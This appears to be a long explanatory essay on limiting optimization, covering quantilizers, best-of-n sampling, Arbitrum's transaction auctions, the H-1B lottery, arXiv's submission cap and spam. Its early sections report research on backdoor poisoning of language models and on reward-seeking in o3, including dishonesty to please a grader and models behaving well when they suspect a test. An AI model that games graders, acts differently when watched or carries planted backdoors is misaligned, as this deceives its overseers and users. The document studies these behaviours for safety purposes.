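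The agent learned to say nothing. The student often said nothing back, which counted as neutral and scored half a point. Because the conversation had a fixed length, many empty exchanges scored more than a few friendly ones. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges. It used most of its budget in the first few replies. Staying silent after that used almost none, because a model given a silent conversation assigns high probability to more silence.

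GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the unmodified teacher to the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent in 89%. When Cohen and colleagues allowed longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent. A low average divergence from the teacher per word is therefore not reassuring, since one large change near the beginning can affect everything that follows.

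The experiment supports only part of the theorem. It confirms that an agent can easily push an imitator into simple behavior that people would hardly ever show, but not that the highest-scoring strategies are usually simple, which the theorem also needs. The resulting behavior, a teacher staying silent, is also not catastrophic. Unlike the ideal imitator, real models don't consider every possible program, though Cohen and colleagues argue that better imitators might resemble the ideal one more closely.

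A limit on individual options works better here than a KL budget. If the imitator gives the dangerous program a one-in-a-million chance, a quantilizer that draws whole plans will still rarely follow it, unless q is tiny. But its designers might have assumed the chance was zero, because the people in the data would never do such a thing. The limit applies to what the imitator might do, which is harder to know than what those people would do.

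Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model. It keeps a set of plausible theories about the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one theory gives deleting files zero probability, so does the reference model. The probabilities may add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a human for help. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if the set includes the true theory, staying close to this reference model is at least as strict as staying close to the human. But nobody knows how to build a practical version, and the method would probably also prevent a very capable AI from performing at its best.

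### Testing quantilizers directly

The 2019 experiment by Carey, mentioned earlier for its mismatch with the theory, used three standard computer games with a flawed score in each.

| Game | What the designer wanted | What the agent's score measured | How the maximizer gamed it | Human games recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Reach the finish quickly | How far right the car was | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | 901 |
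| Hopper | Stay up and move forward | How far the robot leaned forward | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | A high score without trapping the ball | The game's own score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

To make a quantilizer, Carey ranked the human games by the flawed score and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction q, with q ranging from 50% down to 1%. The imitation agent learned from all the games, and the maximizers used reinforcement learning.

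The quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three games, but they beat plain imitation only in Hopper. There, the quantilizer with q at 1% did much better than imitation, but higher values of q made little difference.

A shortage of examples may explain part of this. The top 1% of recordings is about 38 games for Hopper, but nine for Mountain Car and four for Video Pinball. A network trained on four games may play badly for reasons unrelated to the flawed score. In Video Pinball, the agents' scores also didn't clearly rise as q fell, so the quantilizers were hardly optimizing. Video Pinball is therefore a poor test of the theorem, even though it was the only one of the three games to which the guarantee applied.

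Carey's method also weakens the guarantee. The theorem limits how often a quantilizer picks each option in the pool, but a network trained on a few games may do things that no player did. The 1/q ceiling that holds for the recordings then holds only approximately for the agent. Best-of-n avoids this problem when it draws directly from a model, because it chooses only answers that the model produced.

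### Outsiders can write to the pool

Best-of-n and quantilizers both multiply the probabilities in a base distribution, so they are safe only if dangerous options are rare in it. A language model's base distribution comes from its training data, and strangers wrote much of that data. An attacker might seem to need to write a large share of it to change what the model does.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included some malicious documents, aiming to install a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only under conditions the attacker has chosen. The number of documents needed was nearly the same for every size of model. The largest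 models had trained on about 43 times as much text as the smallest, so the share of the data that an attacker needed was about 43 times smaller. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned the later fine-tuning stage instead.

This is worse than the earlier arithmetic for planted options, where an attacker's success depended on their share of the pool. If an attacker needs a fixed number of documents, collecting more honest text doesn't dilute the attack. Best-of-n offers little protection against a backdoor that works. A behavior that is very rare on average may be almost certain once the attacker's conditions hold, and a limit of n times that probability rules nothing out. Even plain imitation, with no optimization, would reproduce the behavior.

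The largest models in the experiment were much smaller than the leading ones, and developers can filter their data and test for backdoors. But the result removes one reason to trust a base distribution, namely that a pool of billions of documents is too big for any one person to affect.

### What training selects for

Developers also change the base distribution. Before anyone draws n answers from a modern model, reinforcement learning has usually pushed it toward high scores on many tasks. This can lead to *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that, whether or not developers or users want it.

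Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents implying the reverse.

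Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking their promise to be honest. The table shows how often they broke it.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When the late version believed that the grader wanted honesty, it kept its promise more often than the earlier version did, so it wasn't simply more dishonest. The grader's influence had grown, from a gap of 16 percentage points to one of 78.

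A second test used harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers, on average across 14 sets of tasks. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities. This makes it less likely that the later versions were just better at absorbing whatever was in the documents.

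Højmark and colleagues also tested another model, gpt-oss-120b, after training that rewarded it for cheating on tests. Its average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. Learning to game one kind of score apparently made the model more responsive to graders in general.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the same effect. This was one person's course project on one family of models, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reward-seeking depends on how developers train a model and that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce it.

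### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

A habit can spread in training even if the reward doesn't measure it. Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident and are correct 60% of the time, while the other half sound hesitant and are correct 50% of the time. The grader checks only correctness. If each round of training makes a type of answer more common in proportion to its success rate, confident answers will make up about 55% of the total after one round and, if the success rates stay the same, 86% after ten.

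*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this effect with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the spread of a trait to its correlation with success. In a small artificial system with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, traits that were not in the reward function became more common if they correlated positively with the reward and rarer if they correlated negatively.

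Reward-seeking could spread in this way if thinking about the grader helps a model score well. It also has an advantage over more specific skills, because it might help in every task that has a grader. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 practice attempts. If the developer uses them all on one task, the model gets 10,000 chances to learn that task's tricks and as many to learn to think about the grader. If the developer splits them evenly across 100 tasks, the model gets only 100 chances to learn each task's tricks, but still gets 10,000 to learn to think about graders.

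*Physics of RL*, a post that works through a mathematical version of this argument, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, but the rarer it is, the more varied the training must be. This assumes that reward-seeking is useful and carries over between tasks better than other skills do. Arithmetic and careful reading also carry over, and it would be fine for training to favor them.

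Teun van der Weij and colleagues proposed a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They checked it on real language models, so it might offer a way to test the idea about variety outside a toy model. The o3 results don't test that idea, because Højmark and colleagues compared versions from a single run and did not vary the mix of tasks.

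If more variety does favor reward-seeking, developers can't rely on their usual fix for a model that has learned the wrong lesson, which is to train it on more varied examples so that the wrong lesson no longer earns high scores. A model that correctly works out what each grader rewards will do well on the new examples too.

### Restraint at use, pressure in training

Suppose a model that only imitates people has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful behavior. If a company draws 16 answers from this model and keeps the best one, the chance is at most 16 in a million. If reinforcement learning first raises the model's chance to 1%, the same best-of-16 rule allows the behavior up to 16% of the time. The rule still multiplies the chance by at most 16, but the company is now applying it to a model that training has already pushed toward high scores.

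A company could instead measure how often the trained model causes harm and choose n accordingly. Reward-seeking makes that measurement less trustworthy. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognized a choice between a grader and a user as a test, and sided with the user because they thought the real graders would reward doing so. A model like this might look harmless in every evaluation and behave differently when it believes nobody is grading. The company would then multiply n by a harm rate that is far too low.

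The guarantee is easier to trust if the company draws its answers from a version of the model that has had little or no reinforcement learning. That version is usually less capable, so the company would give up much of what it trained the model for, and it would still have to worry about who wrote the training data.

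## A natural experiment: serving requests in order of arrival

The feed trials couldn't show how posters would behave if a platform changed its rule for everyone at once. Arbitrum, a network for financial transactions, made such a change on April 17, 2025. Until then it had handled requests in the order they arrived, a non-optimizing design. It then began to auction a head start. Because Arbitrum keeps a public record of transactions, including many that fail, researchers could measure how its users responded.

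### How a small edge takes the whole prize

Serving requests in order of arrival looks neutral because it doesn't depend on who is asking or why. Mamageishvili, Kelkar and colleagues add in *Buying Time* (2023) that it is simple to build, and fast because a system can handle each request immediately instead of waiting to compare it with others.

Serving people in order of arrival works well in a bakery, because the second customer can usually buy bread too, but in a financial market the second trader may get nothing. Suppose a digital token sells for $1,000 on one exchange and $1,003 on another. The first trader to buy on the cheaper exchange and sell on the other makes $3, and those trades close the price gap, so a trader who arrives a millisecond later makes nothing. A trader who is always a millisecond faster than everyone else gets every such profit.

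Rivals therefore have a reason to pay for faster connections, and the leader then has to upgrade too. All this spending corrects the price at most a fraction of a second earlier. Mamageishvili and colleagues point out that hiding the contents of requests wouldn't stop the race, because a price change anywhere is enough to start it. Announcing news to traders in random order wouldn't stop it either, because a trader could connect under many dummy identities and hear early through one.

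Stock exchanges have the same problem. In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a remedy called frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at once at a single price. A trader who was one millisecond faster than a rival would benefit only when the deadline fell within that millisecond, or about 1% of the time. Otherwise both traders' orders would enter the same auction, and they would have to compete on price.

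In a later paper, from 2022, Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill found about one race a minute in each stock of the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London, or roughly 500 races per stock in a trading day (cited in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, Capponi and Zhu, 2025). The firms' spending on speed is harder to determine, because they keep it private and can cancel a failed order for free.

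### Why traders sent copies

Arbitrum is a *blockchain*, a shared public record of transactions. It processes transactions faster and more cheaply than Ethereum, a larger blockchain, and settles them on Ethereum in batches. A computer called the *sequencer* sets the order of the transactions. Much of the activity is trading in digital tokens, so price gaps like the one above open all the time.

A faster connection helps less here than on a stock exchange, because transactions pass through several public relays on the way to the sequencer and each adds a random delay. But a trader can send many copies of the same transaction to raise the chance that one arrives quickly. Capponi and Zhu show that, under a standard assumption about the delays, a trader's chance of being first equals their share of all the copies. Copies therefore play the same role here as posts do in the posting contest.

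Like the ten accounts earlier, ten traders competing for a gap worth 100 times the cost of a copy will each send nine copies. If a copy costs a cent, they spend 90 cents in total to win a dollar, and 89 of the 90 copies fail.

This waste is visible because the failed copies stay on the public record, and their senders pay a fee for each. The record is incomplete, though, because in some kinds of trade a trader can replace a pending transaction with a new version, and the old one never appears on the record.

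### Selling a head start

Mamageishvili and colleagues had proposed a rule that combined arrival time with payment. A trader could attach a bid to a transaction, and the sequencer would treat the transaction as if it had arrived earlier, up to a fixed limit. The system that Arbitrum launched, Timeboost, sold a time advantage by the minute instead.

Before each minute, traders had 45 seconds to submit sealed bids. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. In such an auction, traders can safely bid what the minute is worth to them, because their bid decides only whether they win, not what they pay. For the next minute, the sequencer handled the winner's transactions as they arrived and delayed everyone else's by 200 milliseconds. The winner could also resell access to this "express lane". Apart from the delay, the sequencer still processed transactions in order of arrival.

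Capponi and Zhu's model predicts that traders without the head start will largely stop racing. With the same ten traders and a random delay averaging 50 milliseconds per copy, the winner of the auction sends about one copy per price gap, and the other nine together send about one copy for every five gaps. The total falls from 90 to between one and two. Most of the money traders used to spend on failed copies now goes into their bids.

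### Fewer duplicates

To test the prediction, Capponi and Zhu compared Arbitrum with four networks that did not change their ordering rules: Optimism, Base, Polygon and Avalanche. They used daily data from two months before the launch to two months after. They counted every transaction after the first as a duplicate if a sender submitted identical transactions within two seconds.

The comparison controls for lasting differences between the networks and for anything that affected all of them on the same day, such as a market crash. In some versions, Capponi and Zhu also adjusted for trading volume and fees on each network. They then looked at Arbitrum alone, which makes the results easier to read as percentages.

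| Comparison | Change in duplicates |
|---|---|
| Arbitrum against the four other networks | −0.70 standard deviations |
| Same, without the first and last 15 days | −0.56 standard deviations |
| Same as the first row, counting duplicates within five seconds | −0.67 standard deviations |
| Same as the first row, with a false launch date of April 2 | −0.32 standard deviations (could be chance) |
| Arbitrum alone, adjusted for trading volume and Ethereum's fees | 44% fewer |
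| Arbitrum alone, also adjusted for Arbitrum's own fees and price swings | 36% fewer |

The 36% figure is less certain statistically, and it may also be too low. Duplicates cause congestion, which raises Arbitrum's fees, so adjusting for those fees can hide part of the improvement.

The false launch date tests the method. Its later period still includes the true launch, so a steady fall that began on April 17 should have given about −0.56. The actual result was −0.32, which implies that duplicates on Arbitrum were unusually high in the two weeks before the launch. Part of the measured fall was therefore a return to normal. Compared with February and March only, the fall is about 0.54 standard deviations instead of 0.70.

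Another weakness is that only one network changed its rule, so the estimate would include the effect of any other change on Arbitrum in mid-April. Still, the fall appears in every version with the true date, and revenue from failed duplicates and auctions rose, as the model predicts. Timeboost very probably reduced duplicates, by roughly 40% in its first two months. That is much less than in the ten-trader example, where duplicates nearly disappeared, perhaps because many duplicates on Arbitrum were unrelated to races that the express lane could decide.

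### Three bidders

Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025), in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, followed Timeboost for much longer, with data up to April 13, 2026. They examined 494,608 auctions and found that three bidders won 99.74% of them. Two were the trading firms Selini Capital and Wintermute. The third, Kairos, was a service that bought access to the express lane by the minute and resold it one transaction at a time.

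An auction can magnify a small edge just as a race does. If a minute is worth $30 to one firm and $29 to another, the first firm wins every time. On Arbitrum, the typical auction drew two bids. One small trader wrote on its forum that Wintermute had enough capital to make a huge number of trades in its minute, so the minute was always worth more to Wintermute, and the only rational choice was to stop bidding.

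With so few bidders, the price could collapse as soon as one stopped competing. Suppose a third firm values the minute at $5. While the first two bid against each other, the winner pays $29. If they both buy access through a reseller, the reseller only has to beat the $5 bid. Something like this happened in February 2026, when Kairos introduced a service designed for the kind of trading Selini and Wintermute did. Both firms moved much of their business to it, and Kairos began to win about 91% of auctions. The average price of a minute fell from between $10 and $30 to $5.65.

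*When Ahead-of-Time Allocation Fails*, a post on the forum of the research company Flashbots, attributes the lost revenue at least as much to weak competition as to selling the lane in advance. Arbitrum's developer, Offchain Labs, began adjusting the minimum bid every minute in April 2026, partly to raise revenue, according to its *Announcement of Dynamic Reserve Price Change* (2026).

Messias and Ferreira Torres also found that 30.49% of the transactions sent through the express lane failed, including 40.8% of those sent by Kairos. In one block (a batch of transactions that the network records together), the first two of Kairos's six transactions succeeded and the other four failed. When Messias and Ferreira Torres replayed each one separately at the start of the block, all six succeeded. Kairos had apparently let several customers pursue the same opportunity. Kairos was paid nothing for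 the four that failed, so its customers had little reason not to try.

Across the whole network, 13.83% of transactions failed before Timeboost and 12.61% afterward. Messias and Ferreira Torres conclude that Timeboost moved spam into the express lane instead of eliminating it. Their figures also show some improvement outside the express lane, where the failure rate fell to about 11.8%. Express-lane transactions made up only 4.52% of the total.

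### How both studies can be right

Capponi and Zhu counted duplicates, which averaged about 68,000 a day on Arbitrum. Messias and Ferreira Torres counted failures of every kind, and their transaction totals average 2.3 million a day before the launch and 3 million after it, so duplicates were 2% or 3% of all transactions. Even if every duplicate had failed, removing 40% of them would have lowered the failure rate by about one percentage point, compared with the actual fall of 1.2 points.

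The close match is partly luck, because other things changed over the longer period. In January 2026, for example, Arbitrum set a new minimum fee as part of an upgrade, according to its *Upgrade notice for ArbOS 51*. Offchain Labs had proposed doubling the fee, partly to reduce spam. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the new fee from that of Timeboost. But the calculation shows that duplicates can fall a lot while failures fall only a little.

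The concentration among bidders is also consistent with Capponi and Zhu's result. In their model, waste falls because traders without the head start expect to lose, so they give up. The model's traders are identical, so a different one could win each minute, but on Arbitrum some traders were much stronger than others and the same few kept winning. Capponi and Zhu also find that when there are many traders, giving the head start to several at once can reduce waste further, but Arbitrum never tried this.

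Replacing the neutral rule thus removed some waste and concentrated control of the express lane in three firms, though more than 95% of the network's transactions went outside the lane. Order of arrival may also have favored a few firms, but that is harder to measure because a race, unlike a public auction, leaves no official list of winners.

The Arbitrum traders who wanted to exploit the new rule were unusually well equipped to do so. They are professionals whose software can send another copy of a request in milliseconds for a small fee. People waiting for an apartment or a school place would probably respond to such a rule more slowly and less completely.

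Arbitrum is also a poor test of whether a neutral rule lets bad options crowd out good ones, because users hardly care which trader closes a price gap, whereas they care which posts fill their feed. Timeboost sold priority instead of ranking requests by merit, so its record is weak evidence of how a merit-based ranking would have performed.

### Bidding for each transaction

Arbitrum has since dropped Timeboost. In *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), Offchain Labs proposed letting traders bid for each transaction separately. It argued that many of the early bidders had left and that bidding in advance for a whole minute required custom software. Entropy, a firm that had studied Timeboost with Offchain Labs, supported the proposal. By its count, 87% of arbitrage between exchanges on Arbitrum bypassed the express lane.

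The new system went live on September 23, 2026, according to Arbitrum's *Upgrade notice for ArbOS 61* (2026). Arbitrum's *Introduction to PGA (Priority Gas Auctions)* explains that the sequencer now collects transactions for 125 milliseconds and sorts them by the fee each sender offers, using arrival time only to break ties. Transactions that don't fit move up the order after each round, so someone who offers no extra fee doesn't wait indefinitely. This is close to what Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed for stock exchanges, except that traders pay their own bids instead of a common price.

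Evidence from Base, which also sorts transactions by fee, suggests that speed will still matter under this system, but much less. In *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition*, Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili (2026) studied Base after it began fixing the order of transactions every 200 milliseconds. Weighted by value, at most 1.9% to 2.7% of contested opportunities went to a lower bidder because a higher bid arrived too late. All three researchers work at Offchain Labs, which has an interest in the new design, but others can check the public records they used.

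Sorting by fee alone doesn't stop flooding. On Base, some traders send many transactions that search for a price gap only when they run, and most find none. Wu and Öz (2026), in *To Wait or To Probe*, found that this probing accounted for 23% of arbitrage activity but 95% of spam. Probing became less competitive when Base began setting the order more often, because a transaction that searches many exchanges takes up more space and is less likely to fit into an early slot. A higher minimum fee then drove out traders who found too few gaps to cover the fees on their failed attempts.

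## Case reports: open queues and lotteries under mass entry

Traders flooded Arbitrum's queue because each extra copy of a request cost them very little. Visa applications, research papers and bug reports used to take real work, so a rule that treated all entries equally came close to treating all people equally. That stops being true once one person can make many entries with little effort.

### One person with many names

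The obvious defense is to allow one entry per person, but the organizer must then know whether two names belong to the same person. Douceur studied this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) for networks of computers that can identify one another only through messages. In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as many participants.

Without a trusted authority, a computer can test newcomers itself or rely on others to vouch for them. If the test is a puzzle that takes a laptop an hour, someone with the computing power of 1,000 laptops can solve 1,000 puzzles at once and pass as 1,000 participants. If the tests are spread over a month, the same machines can pass as 720,000. Vouching is no safer, because if three participants must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker who gets three false names accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others.

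Douceur concluded that without a central authority such attacks are always possible, except under conditions that no large system meets, such as participants having nearly equal resources. Requiring money or another resource for each entry limits how many false names an attacker can use, but doesn't prevent them. Running a central authority is also expensive. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that ensuring each person has only one identity takes a manual or in-person process, and that someone must also cancel lost and stolen identities. Lottery organizers have an advantage over the computer systems Douceur studied, because they can use passports that governments have already issued.

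### The H-1B lottery

The H-1B visa lets US employers temporarily hire foreign workers for jobs that require specialized knowledge and a degree. The law allows 85,000 new visas a year, with some exemptions, and US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) holds a lottery when employers want more. Employers once had to file a full petition, often a long one, to enter. Since 2020 they have needed only a short online registration, which at first cost $10.

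An employer may register a worker only once, but several employers can register the same worker. Until 2024, each registration was a separate entry in the lottery. USCIS's *H-1B Electronic Registration Process* (2026) gives figures on what followed.

| Year of the draw | Eligible registrations | Share for people with more than one |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 269,424 | 10% |
| 2021 | 301,447 | 30% |
| 2022 | 474,421 | 35% |
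| 2023 | 758,994 | 54% |
| 2024 (first draw by person) | 470,342 | 10% |
| 2025 | 343,981 | 2% |

In the first round of the 2023 draw, USCIS selected 110,791 registrations, or 14.6%. Someone with one registration therefore had about a 15% chance, while someone with five had

1 − (1 − 0.146)⁵ ≈ 55%

These odds are averages, and people with advanced US degrees had better odds. The four extra registrations cost $40, or about a dollar for each percentage point gained.

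USCIS later selected more registrations, bringing the total to 188,400. That raised a person's chance of selection to about 25% with one registration and 76% with five. Fewer of that year's winning registrations led to petitions, as we would expect if some people had won several times, because nobody can use two visas.

In *FY 2024 H-1B Initial Registration Period Updates* (2023), USCIS raised "serious concerns" that companies were working together to improve a worker's chances, even though every employer had been required to declare, under penalty of perjury, that it was not doing this. Still, some workers may really have had five job offers.

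From 2024, USCIS drew people instead of registrations and identified them by passport or travel document. Every employer that registered a selected person may file a petition. USCIS (2024) reported that registrations fell by 38.6% in one year, while the number of people registered hardly changed, from about 446,000 to 442,000. The average number of registrations per person fell from 1.70 to 1.06. The fee stayed at $10, so it can't explain the fall, although fraud investigations may have contributed.

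A person with one registration now had a 26% chance in the first round, up from 15%. Their chance over the whole year rose less, from 25% to roughly 29%, because the extra selections in 2023 had already made up for many of the wasted places. For a person with five registrations, the chance over the whole year fell from 76% to the same 29%.

In 2025 the fee rose to $215, and the number of people registered fell to about 339,000. *Analyzing the FY 2027 Lottery Data*, by the law firm Adams and Reese, argues that the higher fee made employers more selective. But that fee would have done little to deter multiple registrations, because the four extra registrations in 2023 would have cost $860, which is not much for raising the chance of a well-paid job by 40 percentage points.

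The 2026 draw was the first to favor higher pay. The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) gives each person one to four tickets, depending on which of four official wage levels the job offer reaches. If each ticket has a 10% chance, a person's chances are about 10%, 19%, 27% and 34%, from the lowest level to the highest.

The wage level is a proxy for skill, and employers can try to game it. It depends on how the salary compares with others in the same occupation and area, so the same salary might earn more tickets under a different job code or in a town where wages are lower. The department discusses public comments about both tactics in its rule.

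Registrations fell by another 38.5% in 2026, to 211,600, and USCIS said this showed the days of abuse were over, according to the Miami Herald. But people already averaged only 1.01 registrations each in 2025, so few duplicates were left to remove. The new weighting may have discouraged employers with junior jobs to fill. Another likely cause is a new $100,000 fee, which applies to workers hired from outside the US, according to Bloomberg Law's *Employers Hit H-1B Worker Cap for Fiscal Year 2027, USCIS Says* (2026).

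### arXiv's cap

Researchers use arXiv, a free online archive, to share papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators check each submission against basic standards but don't rank the papers. Their time is the scarce resource, and a bad paper can take up as much of it as a good one.

arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. On October 1, 2026, it limited everyone to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained that there used to be a practical limit on how fast people could write papers, and moderators stepped in only when someone went well above it. AI has removed that limit. Boboris called the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. September's submissions had also produced almost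 9,000 support tickets.

arXiv's other reason was fairness. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result. Gault (2026) reports this along with arXiv's earlier attempts to control the flood. In late 2025 it stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review, and in May 2026 it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work.

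Since January 2026, newcomers to arXiv have also needed an endorsement from an established author in their field. Before that, an email address from a reputable institution was enough, according to Jones (2026). Because newcomers need only one endorsement, Douceur's argument implies that a single dishonest or careless endorser could let in any number of them. False names are harder to create on arXiv than in Douceur's networks, but a real person willing to endorse strangers would make false names unnecessary.

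Submissions still rose in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily average rose by only about 1%. Submissions had been growing by almost 3% a month, so the cap may have slowed growth slightly. One month of data is too little to tell, especially because submissions vary with the academic calendar.

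The cap is also easy to avoid because it counts only the person who submits a paper, not the co-authors. telescoper (2026), a blogger who supports open-access publishing, expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) notes that arXiv itself advises co-authors to coordinate, and that paper mills, businesses that mass-produce papers, can do the same. Avasthi argues that the limit will instead constrain honest researchers, such as a lab with three papers ready after two years of work or a student posting thesis chapters. Rejected papers also count toward the limit, so one moderator's doubtful decision can use up half of an author's monthly allowance.

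Avasthi would rather have machines check whether a paper's claims match its data and code, and fast-track papers that include such evidence. Faking convincing evidence for thousands of empty papers is harder than writing them. But the evidence would then become a proxy for real research, and AI models that can write papers are getting better at producing plausible data. The cap is cruder, but it gives authors no score to game.

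### Email and bug reports

Email began with almost no barriers to sending. In 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketing manager at a computer company, sent an advertisement to about 400 people on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and the network delivered it. Sending became so cheap that spam could be profitable even when nearly everyone ignored it. In the 2008 study *Spamalytics*, researchers infiltrated a network of hijacked computers and tracked nearly 350 million messages advertising a fake pharmacy. The messages led to 28 attempted purchases worth about $2,700, which is less than a spammer would have paid at a thousandth of a cent per message.

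In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed deterring spam by requiring the sender's computer to solve a puzzle for each message. Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated in 2004 that any puzzle hard enough to stop spammers would also stop many honest senders, because spammers could use hijacked computers to solve the puzzles. Douceur's argument about unequal resources also applies here.

Identity checks help only a little. Since 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to prove which internet domain a message comes from. This makes it harder to impersonate a bank, but a spammer can still register 500 domains.

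Email providers therefore rely mainly on filters. The security company Kaspersky classed a little under half of the world's email in 2025 as spam, and Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion messages a day. If half of incoming mail is spam, a filter that catches 99.9% lets through about one spam message for every 1,000 wanted ones. Filters also sometimes hide wanted messages, and spammers keep testing new wording against them.

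Many inboxes still show messages newest first. This order works well because a heavily optimized filter has already removed most of the spam that would otherwise flood the inbox.

In 2019, the software project curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, began paying for reports of security flaws through an open queue. By early 2026 it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that more than 15% of reports used to describe real flaws, but that the share fell below 5% in 2025 as people sent in AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. Three or four people each spent at least half an hour on every report. At a 5% success rate, that is at least 30 hours of work for each real flaw, compared with about 10 at 15%.

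The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026 but kept accepting reports. As in the posting contest, a smaller prize should mean fewer entries, though reputation still gives people a reason to report. By spring Stenberg was describing a different problem, with less junk but a great many reports, many of them good. Ending the payments may have helped, but AI models had also become better at finding real flaws. Even mostly good reports can overwhelm a small team that has to read them all.

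### Lotteries that don't make the news

These cases are not a fair sample. Journalists and officials write about a lottery when somebody abuses it, and a school that draws names for its last ten places without incident gets no coverage. The cases show how mass entry can happen and which responses reduced it, but not how often open queues and lotteries fail.

In 2013 the Health Research Council of New Zealand began awarding its Explorer Grants, which support unusual research ideas, partly by lottery. A panel checks whether each proposal is workable and could be transformative, and a random draw picks the winners from those that pass. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only when its reviewers can't separate proposals close to the funding line. In a survey of Explorer Grant applicants published in 2020, 63% of respondents considered the lottery acceptable.

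The New Zealand scheme ran for more than a decade without any widely reported flood of entries. It is a satisficer that chooses at random among the proposals that pass expert review, so a planted proposal has to get past the reviewers before it can win. People also apply under their own names, usually through an institution that knows them, and until recently a proposal took days to write.

AI is now removing that last protection. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, which awards grants through peer review, limited researchers to six applications a year after one submitted more than 40 in a single round. Judging proposals on merit doesn't prevent mass submissions, because somebody still has to read them.

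### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | Example | Optimization it brings back | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Passports in the H-1B lottery | None | The organizer, and people without accepted documents |
| Quota | arXiv's two papers a month | None | Honest people with a lot to submit |
| Price | The $215 H-1B fee | None for merit, but it favors people who can pay | Entrants with little money |
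| Filter | Spam filters, grant panels | Some, because entries must reach a pass mark | Whoever runs it, and honest entrants it rejects by mistake |
| Ranking | H-1B wage levels, in a mild form | The most, because every increase in score can help | Low scorers, and everyone if entrants game the score |

An identity check is the best first choice when a few people make many entries. In the H-1B lottery, it removed most duplicates within a year, without anyone having to decide which workers were better. A quota needs such a check, because otherwise people can get around it with extra names.

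Neither measure helps much when the flood comes from many different people. About 21,000 researchers submitting two papers each could have produced arXiv's October record without breaking the rule. A higher price might deter some of them, but it would also deter researchers at poorer universities, so a large flood of this kind usually leads to filtering.

A filter puts less pressure on entrants than a ranking does, because they gain nothing by scoring far above the pass mark. But it still needs an identity check. Suppose 100 researchers each submit a good proposal for 20 grants, and someone else uses AI to write 50 that are just good enough to pass. In a draw among all 150, that person will win six or seven grants on average. If each person can enter only once, that person will have about a 20% chance of winning a single grant.

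## Case record: AI companies and limits on their own systems

In the cases above, an organizer could impose the repair, as when USCIS changed its lottery and arXiv set caps for its users. Nobody has that authority over all the companies that build the most capable AI, so each company has mostly decided for itself whether to hold back. The record consists of a few decisions and proposals from 2025 and 2026, most of them by two rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI. It shows the companies' stated reasons, but not what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

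### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

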